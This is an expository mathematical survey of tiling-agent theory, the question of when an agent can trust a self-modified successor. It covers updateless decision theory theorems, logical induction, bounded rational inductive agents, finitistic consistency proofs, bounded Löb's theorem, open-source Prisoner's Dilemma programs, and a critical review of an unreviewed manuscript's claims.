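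In this theory, a policy π maps each observation, which includes the agent's memory, to an action. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. On observing *o*, it takes the action *a* with the highest E(*u* | π(*o*) = *a*), the expected utility under the prior given that the agent responds to *o* with *a*. A later version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can disagree when several responses must be coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a button twice, with its memory erased in between, and knows each time whether it is on the first or second press. Two green presses pay $10, two red presses pay $5, and a mixed pair pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other press is green with probability *q*, then green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*). UDT 1.0 presses red whenever *q* is below 1/3. UDT 1.1 compares all four combinations of presses and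 presses green twice.

UDT 1.1 tiles almost by definition. If a policy's utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, then for every policy that includes self-modification, another behaves identically without it, so the self-modifying policy cannot be strictly better. But this agent fixes all its responses in one big computation, so no predecessor ever has to trust a successor whose choice it cannot predict. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying for the same reason that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave for the Vingean principle, and they turned to UDT 1.0. Their first theorem about UDT 1.0 assumed that the agent never falls into traps like the one with the buttons. They were unhappy with this too, because the agent then trusts itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and never reasons about how it makes decisions.

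### Five assumptions and a six-line proof

In the main theorem, the agent responds to an observation *o* now and will respond to another observation *o*′ at some other point. One of its options at *o* is a self-modifying action *m* that fixes its response to *o*′. Two abbreviations make the assumptions easier to read:

V(*a*) = E(*u* | π(*o*) = *a*)

W(*a*, *b*) = E(*u* | π(*o*) = *a* and π(*o*′) = *b*)

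Quotation marks again indicate something that the agent can describe without having worked it out. "Own best" is the response to *o*′ that UDT 1.0 picks, which is the *b* that maximizes E(*u* | π(*o*′) = *b*). "Joint best" is the *b* in the pair (*a*, *b*) that maximizes W(*a*, *b*). From here on, *a* ranges over the actions that modify nothing.

- *Limited Self-Modification.* This is the restriction mentioned earlier: *m* changes the response to just one other observation, *o*′, and the new response *b* modifies nothing.
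- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* V(*m*) = W(*m̂*, *b*). Here *m̂* is an imitation of *m* that looks the same from outside and changes nothing, like a robot that only pretends to solder its own circuits. Rewriting the response to *o*′ is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite it and then responding with *b* anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* max<sub>a</sub> E(*u* | π(*o*) = *a* and π(*o*′) = "joint best") ≥ max<sub>a,b</sub> W(*a*, *b*). The agent's estimate for "whatever the best response turns out to be" is at least as high as its estimate for the best response that anyone could name. ("Argmax" means the option at which a maximum is reached.)
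- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that "own best" and "joint best" are the same response. The two buttons break this assumption when *q* is below 1/3, because red is then the best single press and green belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that its response to *o*′ will be "own best". It need not know which response that is.

Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof is a chain of comparisons that starts with the value of *m*.

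1. V(*m*) = W(*m̂*, *b*), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most max<sub>a</sub> W(*a*, *b*), because *m̂* is one of the actions that modify nothing.
3. That is at most max<sub>a,b′</sub> W(*a*, *b*′), because *b* is one of the possible responses.
4. That is at most max<sub>a</sub> E(*u* | π(*o*) = *a* and π(*o*′) = "joint best"), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. That equals max<sub>a</sub> E(*u* | π(*o*) = *a* and π(*o*′) = "own best"), by Action Coordination.
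6. That equals max<sub>a</sub> V(*a*), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain of the condition on *o*′, so dropping it changes nothing.

So *m* is worth no more than the best action that modifies nothing. Lines 2 and 3 use only the definition of a maximum. Line 4 replaces a written-out response with a description of it, and is the only step where the agent trusts a choice it hasn't worked out. An older variant in the paper's appendix uses a simpler form of this trust but needs a stronger coordination assumption, that learning its response to one observation never changes the agent's best response to another.

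### Knowing the value of a choice without knowing the choice

Suppose that on day 2,000 the successor must pick one of two programs for calculating the digit of π. Under the predecessor's prior, waiting and then using program X is worth 0.80, and waiting and then using program Y is worth 0.60. The successor will pick the program with the higher value, but the predecessor has not compared the two values and assigns only 70% probability to the successor picking X. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.74, while a rewrite that forces the successor to use X is worth 0.80. The predecessor therefore has a motive to rewrite itself, even though the successor would have picked X anyway.

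Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the predecessor to assign a value of at least 0.80 to "the program my successor picks". Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", because the agent need not know its future action but must estimate the action's value as accurately as if it did.

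Their objection can be made sharper. If the agent is certain of both Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, conditioning on "π(*o*′) is the joint best" does not change its beliefs. The left side of Faith in Joint Argmax is then the value of the best present action, averaged over the responses to *o*′ that the agent thinks it might give. This average can equal the maximum only if every response with positive probability reaches that maximum. So an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can meet all five assumptions only if it is already certain to give an optimal response or thinks that all the responses it might give are equally good. In the first case, its expectations for the other responses are undefined in ordinary probability theory, because they are conditional on events of probability zero.

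An agent with incoherent beliefs could give X a probability of 70% and still value "whatever I pick" at 0.80, as a logical inductor might on any particular day, or even at 0.95. The assumption is an inequality, so an agent that wildly overrates its future choices satisfies it and never wants to rewrite itself, however badly it goes on to choose. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee good results.

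The requirement must also hold on the day of the decision. If the agent's estimate for "whatever I pick" only approaches the best nameable value asymptotically, the gap could still be 0.06 on day 1,000, which is enough to make the rewrite attractive. The predecessor couldn't easily detect this gap, because measuring it requires the comparison it left to its successor.

Demski and colleagues also worry that line 4 puts one expectation inside another and so needs probabilities that refer to themselves. They suggest that the 2013 reflection principle could supply these, but since nobody can compute that system, the improved theorem would still be unrealistic.

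### When thinking takes the place of observing

In the digit example, the successor is better informed because a calculation has finished. An agent that does the calculation in its own head observes nothing new between day 1,000 and day 2,000, so UDT has no new observation on which to base the successor's better answer. Demski and colleagues therefore propose that a policy assign actions to complete states of belief. They see two obstacles to doing this with a logical inductor.

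One problem is that the inductor's early prices are a terrible prior, since closure under finite perturbations allows them to be almost anything. An agent that updates eventually leaves them behind, but an updateless agent keeps using them. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever this is to its advantage. They illustrate the idea with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, drawn uniformly, and the agent first watches some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, the best policy is to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless. So UDT learns from evidence exactly when the predictor conditions on that evidence. Nobody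 has yet shown how to make it learn from finished calculations in the same way.

The other obstacle is that a sentence listing every price the inductor assigns on a given day is far longer than any sentence it prices that day. But UDT has to assign probabilities to such sentences, because the lists now serve as observations. Sam Eisenstat proposed a way around this in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix as *Bayesian logical induction*.

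Eisenstat starts from a logical inductor Q whose prices respect "and", "or" and "not" exactly. On each day, he calls a sentence *small* if the traders in the algorithm buy or sell it, and *large* otherwise. Changing the prices of large sentences does not violate the logical induction criterion, provided that the number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial. He uses this freedom to build a second inductor P from Q.

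- For small sentences, P has the same prices as Q, apart from some rounding that keeps the number of possible price lists finite.
- Conditional on the sentence "Q's price list on a certain later day is L", P's price for any φ is the price of φ in L. If the condition mentions several days, the latest list counts.
- P's probabilities for tomorrow's lists have to average out to today's prices: P<sub>n−1</sub>(φ) = Σ<sub>L</sub> P<sub>n−1</sub>("L is the list on day *n*") · L(φ).

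Under these rules, each daily change in P's prices is a Bayesian update on the sentence that gives the new list. The last rule is *no expected net update*, in the exact form that holds for an ideal Bayesian.

Although the rule is exact, it only relates the agent's own numbers to each other. It does not limit how far tomorrow's actual list can be from the one the agent expects, and a predecessor needs that limit. Suppose the price of φ today is 0.50 and tomorrow's list might put it at 0.20, 0.50 or 0.80. Probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for the three lists satisfy the rule, but so do probabilities of 0, 1 and 0. The second set makes the agent certain that nothing will change, so when a price does change, it has to update on something it thought impossible. Demski and colleagues point out that this solution is always available and call it unsatisfying, since the agent's small beliefs probably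 do not imply that prices will stay the same.

Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to close the remaining gaps. They would like the expectation of A + B to equal the sum of the two expectations even when large sentences are involved. Martín Soto suggested also requiring that an agent that believes "φ holds of everything" believe φ of each particular thing to the same extent. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these constraints would allow UDT 1.0 to work under computational uncertainty and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, "if still woefully unrealistic". Soto and Demski had earlier specified a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues do not think it is very good, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, an undated page for applicants to a research mentoring programme, Demski writes of "fundamental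 unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

### Agents that test what hypotheses promise

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard for choices directly, without requiring the agent to assign probabilities to everything. In each round, the agent faces a new decision, picks one of finitely many options, announces an *estimate* of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards of the options it did not pick remain undefined.

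The agent learns from a set of *hypotheses*, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. A *bounded rational inductive agent* (BRIA) must meet two conditions.

- *No overestimation.* Over the first T rounds, the average of its estimates minus the average of its rewards tends to zero or stays below zero as T grows.
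- *Coverage.* Suppose that in infinitely many rounds some hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. Then the agent must have tested that hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the tests must discredit it. This means that the rewards received in the test rounds, minus the rewards promised, add up to a total that falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

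An example shows how the two conditions work together. In round *t*, let the agent choose between a sure reward x<sub>t</sub> and a bet that pays the 2<sup>t</sup>-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly x<sub>t</sub>. This promise is always kept, so no test can refute the hypothesis, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least x<sub>t</sub>. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict such remote digits better than by guessing, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis also passes its tests, as would one with any other promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least roughly the larger of x<sub>t</sub> and 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate on average, it has to earn that much, which it can do only by taking the better option in almost every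 round.

The word "almost" allows exceptions in any finite number of rounds and in any vanishing fraction of them. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that no theory could immediately tell a reasoner how to bet on an arbitrary mathematical question. Their criterion requires only that the agent *learn* to choose well.

Their proof that BRIAs exist does give an explicit finite-time bound on overestimation, however. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward that it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. To keep neglected hypotheses in contention, each hypothesis also receives an allowance, which in their example is 1/(*n* · *i*²) for the *i*-th hypothesis in round *n*. Once a hypothesis has had positive wealth, its wealth cannot fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimation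 can never exceed the total allowance. That total is about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, so the agent's estimates have exceeded its rewards by at most 0.0123 per round on average. After a million rounds, the average is at most 0.000024.

Nothing comparable holds for coverage. A hypothesis that has not yet won an auction can bid only what it has saved from its allowance. With the example allowance, the third hypothesis can afford a bid of 0.5 after about 50 rounds, the fifth after about 150,000, and the tenth after about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. A different allowance would change these times, but the criterion does not require any particular allowance. So this agent quickly stops overrating what it does but may take an extremely long time to try something better.

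Two other features limit what BRIAs can contribute to tiling. First, BRIAs are myopic, because the criterion concerns the reward in the present round, while the effects of a rewrite come later. Second, a BRIA cannot be one of its own hypotheses. Suppose that it covers every hypothesis that runs within some time limit, and that in infinitely many rounds it has at least two options and estimates less than 1. If the BRIA itself ran within the limit, some hypothesis could compute its choice in those rounds, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, which violates coverage. A successor with the same computing time as the agent therefore need not be among the alternatives that coverage requires the agent to test.

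### An error that vanishes on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to combine these ideas into a tiling theorem for agents that make mistakes. The manuscript names no author and has no date, but it cites a text from September 2025, so it must be later. It shows no sign of peer review, and its claims are best treated as a proposal whose steps the reader has to check.

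The first claim holds up. Suppose that Faith in Joint Argmax is off by ε, meaning that the left side may fall short of the right side by at most that much. Line 4 of the proof then adds ε, and the other lines stay as they were. The conclusion becomes

V(*m*) ≤ max<sub>a</sub> V(*a*) + ε.

In the example with programs X and Y, ε is 0.06 and the rewrite looks exactly 0.06 better than waiting, so the bound cannot be improved. An agent that knows such an ε on the day it decides, and rewrites itself only if the expected gain exceeds ε, will never rewrite itself. The same ε must cover every observation *o*′ whose response an available action could change.

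The second claim is that ε shrinks as the agent learns. The manuscript's model has a finite table with a fixed true value for every pair of responses to *o* and *o*′. In each round, the agent picks a pair and receives a reward, and each pair's rewards average out to its true value. For each pair, one hypothesis recommends that pair and promises slightly less than its value. Coverage then pushes the agent's estimates up to the value of the best pair. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, its average reward must rise to the same level. So its average *regret*, defined here as the value of the best pair minus the value of the pair it picks, tends to zero. Given the model, this argument is also sound.

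An average that tends to zero is a much weaker guarantee than an error that tends to zero. Suppose the error is 1 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 on all other days. By day 1,000 there have been 31 bad days, for an average error of 0.031, and by day 1,000,000 the average is 0.001. Yet the agent is completely wrong on day 1,024, and again on infinitely many later days. (The sum of these errors is infinite as well, so they would also defeat an endless chain of handovers.)

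Such a pattern could arise under the manuscript's most ambitious theorem, which it describes as tiling without structural assumptions about the table. The theorem requires the agent to explore every pair infinitely often, but in a fraction of rounds that tends to zero. An agent that explores only on the square-numbered days meets this requirement, and on those days it may pick the worst pair in the table.

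If the errors lie between 0 and 1 and their average tends to zero, large errors become rare, in the sense that the share of days with an error above 0.01 also tends to zero. This would reassure a predecessor whose day of decision is like a random draw from a very long period, although the predecessor would still need to know how long the period must be. It doesn't help if chances to rewrite oneself come at special times. In the example, if they came only on square-numbered days, the error would be 1 at every such chance.

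The manuscript then extends the regret result to Faith in Joint Argmax, but this step has a gap. Regret depends on what the agent picks, while Faith in Joint Argmax concerns what the agent *expects* of its own pick. Suppose an agent picks program X every time but always gives 50% probability to picking Y. Its regret is zero in every round, but it estimates 0.70 for "whatever I pick" and 0.80 for X, so a rewrite always looks attractive. For the two estimates to converge, the agent would also have to learn to predict its own choices well enough, and the manuscript needs a proof of that for this particular estimate.

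The proofs also rely on things that the cited papers do not provide. One lemma uses a "BRIA rule" by which the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but Oesterheld and colleagues have no such rule. Their agent gives one estimate per round, for the option it takes, so it has no separate estimates for a rewrite and its alternatives. The manuscript also assumes the coherence constraints of Demski and colleagues, who only conjecture that some version of them would be enough. Finally, it treats its agent as a BRIA built on a Bayesian logical inductor, although Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the BRIA criterion can be modified to imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

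The manuscript also claims that its conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. For the condition that rewards track the true values in the table, the argument relies on the converse of the regret theorem. The theorem shows that average regret tends to zero if rewards track values, but this does not imply that regret persists when tracking fails. An agent that happens to pick the best pair every time has zero regret, whatever its rewards are.

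Even if all these steps were repaired, the theorem would not cover the case where trust is hardest. The manuscript emphasizes that it needs no separate assumption of self-trust, but this is because it values both the rewritten and the unmodified successor at the prices of a single round. The agent also chooses its responses to *o* and *o*′ jointly, which is close to what made the theorem for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying. In the digit example, the predecessor would compare a rewrite with waiting as if its successor on day 2,000 still had the beliefs of day 1,000. But waiting can be worth 0.54 instead of 0.45 only because the successor may have finished the calculation by then.

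## Proofs of limited length about a successor

Theorems for learning agents replace proof with estimates, and most give no bound on when their guarantees take hold. A predecessor can instead still require proof, but of a weaker claim. By Löb's theorem, it cannot prove that everything its theory *T* proves is true. But a successor with limited time can write only proofs of limited length, so the predecessor needs to rule out mistakes only in proofs of at most *n* symbols. This is a finite task that a consistent *T* can always complete. The remaining questions are how long the predecessor's proof must be and whether one proof can cover every day.

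### What it costs to rule out a short contradiction

Let Con<sub>T</sub>(*n*) be the sentence "no proof in *T* of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction". Logicians call this a *finitistic consistency* statement. The sentence is short because writing *n* takes only about log *n* digits.

For the digit of π, the predecessor needs only a statement of this kind. Suppose the successor finds a proof of at most *n* symbols that the digit is odd when it is even. *T* can also prove that the digit is even by writing out the calculation, which takes *c* symbols. Together the two proofs give a proof of a contradiction in slightly more than *n* + *c* symbols. So if *T* proves Con<sub>T</sub>(*m*) for an *m* slightly above *n* + *c*, it can also prove that any parity the successor names will be right. The predecessor needs an upper bound on *c* but does not need to know the parity.

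The obvious proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(*n*) checks every string of up to *n* symbols. With a two-letter alphabet and *n* = 1,000, there are about 10<sup>301</sup> of them. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether *T* has a much shorter proof, of length polynomial in *n*. The answer is yes for many theories, as Pudlák reviews in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). *T* can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, though not for all of its own sentences. Since a proof of *n* symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, *T* can prove that each line is true, and so that the last line is not a contradiction. This works for theories that have finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences, and also for Peano arithmetic and the usual axioms of set theory.

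Friedman also showed that the proof needs at least *n*<sup>ε</sup> symbols for some ε > 0. The argument uses a sentence δ that amounts to "This sentence has no proof in *T* of at most *n* symbols". If δ had such a proof, *T* could also refute δ by checking that proof, and so would be inconsistent. Assuming *T* is consistent, every proof of δ is therefore longer than *n* symbols. But δ has a short proof from Con<sub>T</sub>(*m*), for an *m* polynomial in *n*, so any proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(*m*) must be long as well.

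These bounds hold for every *n*, but the theorem does not give numerical values for ε or the degree of the polynomial. Pudlák proves tighter bounds for theories with finitely many axioms, in a proof system with a rule for naming an object once it is proved to exist. In that setting, the proof length is at most proportional to *n* and at least proportional to *n*/log² *n*. The certificate for a calculation of *c* symbols is then almost as long as the calculation, so a predecessor with too little time to compute one digit may also have too little time to write the certificate for it. The certificate is more useful if it covers many digits, because a single proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(1,000,000) applies to every question whose proofs fit within that length.

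Exact trust of this kind extends over polynomial deferrals but not over exponential ones. If *f* doubles its input and the successor's proofs grow polynomially with the date, the predecessor can write its certificate in polynomial time. If *f(n)* = 2<sup>n</sup>, the successor may write proofs of 2<sup>n</sup> symbols, and by Friedman's bound the certificate has at least 2<sup>εn</sup> symbols.

### Successors that use a stronger theory

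A successor might also adopt new axioms. The natural example is *T* + Con(*T*), which adds the axiom that *T* is consistent. Pudlák conjectures that *T* has no proofs of length polynomial in *n* that *T* + Con(*T*) is free of contradictions up to length *n*. The conjecture implies P ≠ NP, so nobody is likely to prove it soon.

*T* can still prove each of these statements by exhaustive checking. But *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) shows that even *T* + Con(*T*) cannot prove that any particular method for writing such proofs works for every *n*. If it could, *T* + Con(*T*) would prove its own consistency.

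A theory can have short proofs that some stronger successors are consistent up to a given length. Pudlák reports an unpublished theorem by Pavel Hrubeš about a theory *S* with finitely many axioms and any theory *T* that extends it. Some true sentence is unprovable in *T*, yet *S* has proofs of length polynomial in *n* that adding this sentence to *S* creates no contradiction up to length *n*. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a more natural case, in which the new axiom is a weakened form of the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The length of these proofs therefore depends on which axiom the successor adds, and not merely on whether its predecessor could prove that axiom.

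### Belief in the same statements

A logical inductor eventually believes such statements about its own theory for any computable proof length *g(n)*, even if it has no time to prove them. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it can also learn to trust a stronger theory. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, an inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to believe that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction up to any computable length.

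| What the predecessor wants to establish | By what means | Cost, or date |
|---|---|---|
| its own theory *T* has no contradiction up to length *n* | proof in *T* | between *n*<sup>ε</sup> and a polynomial in *n*, for many theories |
| a weaker theory *S*, whose consistency *T* proves, has none up to length *n* | proof in *T* | about log *n* |
| *T* + Con(*T*) has none up to length *n* | proof in *T* | more than any polynomial, if the conjecture is right |
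| any consistent, computably axiomatized theory has none up to length *g(n)* | an inductor's price | the price tends to 1, with no date |

The self-referential sentence δ, "I have no proof of at most 2<sup>n</sup> symbols", is believed long before it can be proved. It is true for every *n*, so its shortest proof has more than 2<sup>n</sup> symbols, but it is quick to write down and its price on day *n* tends to 1.

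The predecessor in the example does not need a price very close to 1. Suppose the successor is sure to find a proof by day 2,000, and the price of the relevant consistency statement on day 1,000 is 0.97. If the predecessor's beliefs about the statement and the successor are consistent with each other, it gives the successor a probability of at least 0.97 of being right, and waiting is worth at least 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873. But the theorem allows any price on day 1,000, including 0.97 for a theory whose shortest contradiction has 1,500 symbols. The proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(*n*) takes longer to write but avoids this risk, as long as *T* is sound.

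### Why one proof cannot serve for every day

Finitistic consistency requires a new certificate whenever the successor's proofs get longer. The predecessor could avoid this if it could prove once that all the certificates are right. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, an algorithm can write the proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(*n*) in time polynomial in *n*, and a weak theory of arithmetic proves that this algorithm works for every *n*. So the predecessor can prove "for every *n*, *T* proves Con<sub>T</sub>(*n*)". But it needs "for every *n*, Con<sub>T</sub>(*n*)", which is the consistency of *T*, and a consistent *T* cannot prove that.

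Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some other theory could make this last step. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* shows that no consistent theory can if it includes Peano arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can list. Let *S* be such a theory. If a string of symbols is not a proof of 0 = 1 in *S*, then *S* can prove this by a finite check. If the string is such a proof, then *S* is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the string is not a proof of 0 = 1. Hence *S* proves that, for every string, *S* can prove that the string is not a proof of 0 = 1. If the step were allowed, *S* would prove its own consistency.

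Weaver instead changes the rule that licenses an action. He adds a predicate "assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The extended theory may infer "A is assertible" from A, but has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It proves that all its own theorems are assertible, so a predecessor that may act on assertible sentences can act on whatever its successor proves. Weaver also shows that if the original theory is sound, the extension never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The agent cannot prove that the original theory is sound, so its designers have to trust the theory when they choose the licensing rule.

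### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for a whole family of statements at once. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, for instance "the digit in question on day *k* is odd". Let □<sub>n</sub>φ mean that *T* has a proof of φ with at most *n* symbols. The theorem has these hypotheses:

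- *T* can represent every computable function, can write the number *k* in a multiple of log *k* symbols, and allows abbreviations in proofs.
- A function *E* bounds the cost of checking proofs inside *T*. If φ has a proof of *n* symbols, then *T* can prove this fact in at most *E(n)* symbols, and *T* itself proves that it can.
- The proof budget *f(k)* is computable and grows faster than *E* applied to any multiple of log *k*. If *E* is linear, *f(k)* only has to outgrow every multiple of log *k*.

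Under these conditions there is a threshold k̂ such that if *T* proves

for all *k*: □<sub>f(k)</sub> p(*k*) → p(*k*),

then *T* also proves p(*k*) for all *k* > k̂.

The growth condition involves log *k* because a proof of p(*k*) must contain the number *k*. If *f(k)* is smaller than the number of digits of *k*, no proof of p(*k*) fits within the budget. The assumption is then trivially true, and nothing follows from it.

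The proof follows the derivation of the unbounded theorem but also tracks proof lengths. It uses two intermediate length bounds, *g(k)* and *h(k)*, chosen so that *g* outgrows log *k*, *h* outgrows *E(g(k))*, and *f* outgrows *h*.

1. Self-reference supplies a formula ψ with ψ(*k*) ↔ (□<sub>g(k)</sub> ψ(*k*) → p(*k*)) for all *k*.
2. The proof of line 1 has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular *k* adds only a multiple of log *k* symbols.
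3. Suppose ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most *g(k)* symbols, and *T* can prove this fact in at most *h(k)* symbols. Joining these proofs with line 2 gives a proof of p(*k*) with about *g(k)* + *h(k)* + log *k* symbols, which is less than *f(k)* once *k* is large enough. By the assumption, p(*k*) is then true.
4. Checking a proof of *g(k)* symbols costs at most *E(g(k))*, which is less than *h(k)* once *k* is large enough. So the second supposition in line 3 follows from the first.
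5. Therefore □<sub>g(k)</sub> ψ(*k*) → p(*k*) for all large *k*. By line 1, this is ψ(*k*).
6. *T* has now proved ψ(*k*) for all large *k* in one proof of fixed length. For a particular *k* that takes a multiple of log *k* symbols, which is less than *g(k)* for all *k* above some k̂. So □<sub>g(k)</sub> ψ(*k*) holds.
7. From lines 5 and 6, p(*k*).

Suppose the predecessor could prove, in one proof for all days *k*, that any parity the successor derives in at most *k* symbols is correct. Then, as in the unbounded case, *T* would be inconsistent, because it would prove that every digit after some day is both even and odd. Critch notes that the assumption need hold only from some value of *k* on, so the predecessor can't avoid the inconsistency by restricting its claim to late days.

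For a finite range of days, up to *K*, the predecessor can prove the implication from one certificate Con<sub>T</sub>(*m*), where *m* is slightly above the length of the longest proof and calculation in that range. The certificate's length is polynomial in *m*. The Löbian obstacle returns only when the proof has to cover an unlimited range of days with growing budgets.

The size of k̂ does not matter for this impossibility, because a contradiction about very late digits is still a contradiction. It does matter when Löb's theorem is used to prove something useful, as in Critch's study of programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch's program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise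 defects. For large enough *k*, two copies of this program cooperate, even though they seem bound to wait for each other and then defect. Each of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument. The copies cooperate because "If I find a proof that we cooperate, then we cooperate" follows from how the program is written, so Löb's theorem supplies the proof. Whether it does so for *k* = 1,000 or only for *k* = 10<sup>100</sup> depends on k̂, whose value Critch does not give.

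### A machine-checked version

Critch expected *E* to be linear for practical proof systems, since checking a line mostly means comparing strings, and later work on these programs assumed this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a polynomial bound instead, for Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists in a number of symbols polynomial in ℓ, of degree 16. The Löb argument still works, because it requires checking only proofs whose length is a power of log *k*, and a polynomial in such a length is far below *k* when *k* is large enough.

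Duclaux and colleagues formalized the whole development in Lean 4, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The development has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of them for the polynomial bound alone. Language models wrote most of the code, but this doesn't affect its validity, because the kernel checks every proof regardless of who wrote it and the code adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. A reader still has to check that the ten definitions on which all the results depend express what they should. The work also uncovered an error in the earlier literature. One program there defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and two co-authors stated in 2022 that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large *k* it defects against every opponent.

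The machine-checked Löb theorem has a threshold, but nobody has computed it. The degree of the polynomial gives some idea of how large such thresholds can be. Suppose that checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes exactly ℓ<sup>16</sup> symbols, that every other constant is 1, and that the budget is *k*. The argument then needs *k* to exceed (log<sub>2</sub> *k*)<sup>16</sup>, which stays true only once *k* passes about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup>. If checking took 1,000ℓ symbols instead, the corresponding point would be about 14,000. Neither number is an estimate of the real threshold, because checking may take far fewer symbols than the proven bound.

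Some of the results hold for every length limit *k*, with no threshold. One concerns Critch's program and its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent will defect. Swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions against each other. Critch's program never cooperates with a defector, because it would first have to prove a false statement. It therefore defects, and its mirror image cooperates. This result settled a question that Critch and his co-authors had left open. The argument needs no threshold because it compares the lengths of two proofs without estimating either.

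### Can an agent vouch for its equal?

Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how long a proof that a search has failed must be. Suppose a program looks for a proof, of at most *k* symbols, that it will defect. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So it defects, and "this program defects" is a true sentence with no proof of at most *k* symbols. This is Friedman's sentence δ in the form of a program. It shows that proving a search failed can take more symbols than the search allowed.

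The nine open pairings depend on whether the system can prove Con(*n*) in about *n* symbols, and according to Duclaux and colleagues nobody knows whether it can. The known bounds allow both a proof of *n*<sup>ε</sup> symbols, which would be short enough, and a proof of *n*² symbols, which would be too long. Whether a predecessor can use this method to certify a successor exactly as powerful as itself depends on the same question. Suppose both can write at most *k* symbols. If Con<sub>T</sub>(*k*) takes more than *k* symbols to prove, the predecessor can certify only successors with smaller budgets, although a useful successor would normally have a larger one.

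### A hundred theories, a hundred handovers

A predecessor can use much shorter proofs if it reasons in a stronger theory than its successor's. Let T<sub>0</sub> be Peano arithmetic, and let T<sub>i+1</sub> be T<sub>i</sub> plus the axiom that T<sub>i</sub> is consistent. An agent that uses T<sub>100</sub> can prove that no proof in T<sub>99</sub>, of any length, derives a contradiction. To get the statement for a particular length *n*, it only has to substitute that number, which takes 20 binary digits for *n* = 1,000,000. Pudlák observes that the length of the resulting proof is logarithmic in *n*.

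Trust is also transitive. Suppose R proves that S is consistent, and S proves that *T* is consistent. Then R also proves that *T* is consistent, by the following argument. If *T* had a contradiction, S could verify it and so prove that *T* is inconsistent. But S also proves that *T* is consistent, so S would be inconsistent, contradicting what R proves. The agent that uses T<sub>100</sub> can therefore prove that the theory used by every later agent is consistent.

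Each handover uses up one theory. A chain that starts from T<sub>100</sub> allows 100 handovers, after which the last agent uses Peano arithmetic and cannot vouch in this way for a successor that does the same. If the agents hand over daily from day 1,000, the chain ends on day 1,100. If each waits until the day number has doubled, the chain lasts until about day 1.3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. The designers can start with a longer chain, but they must fix its length in advance and believe all the axioms of its top theory. The last agent can still write certificates for limited proof lengths, though these take more resources. An endless descending chain does not help, since its theories have only the nonstandard models described earlier.

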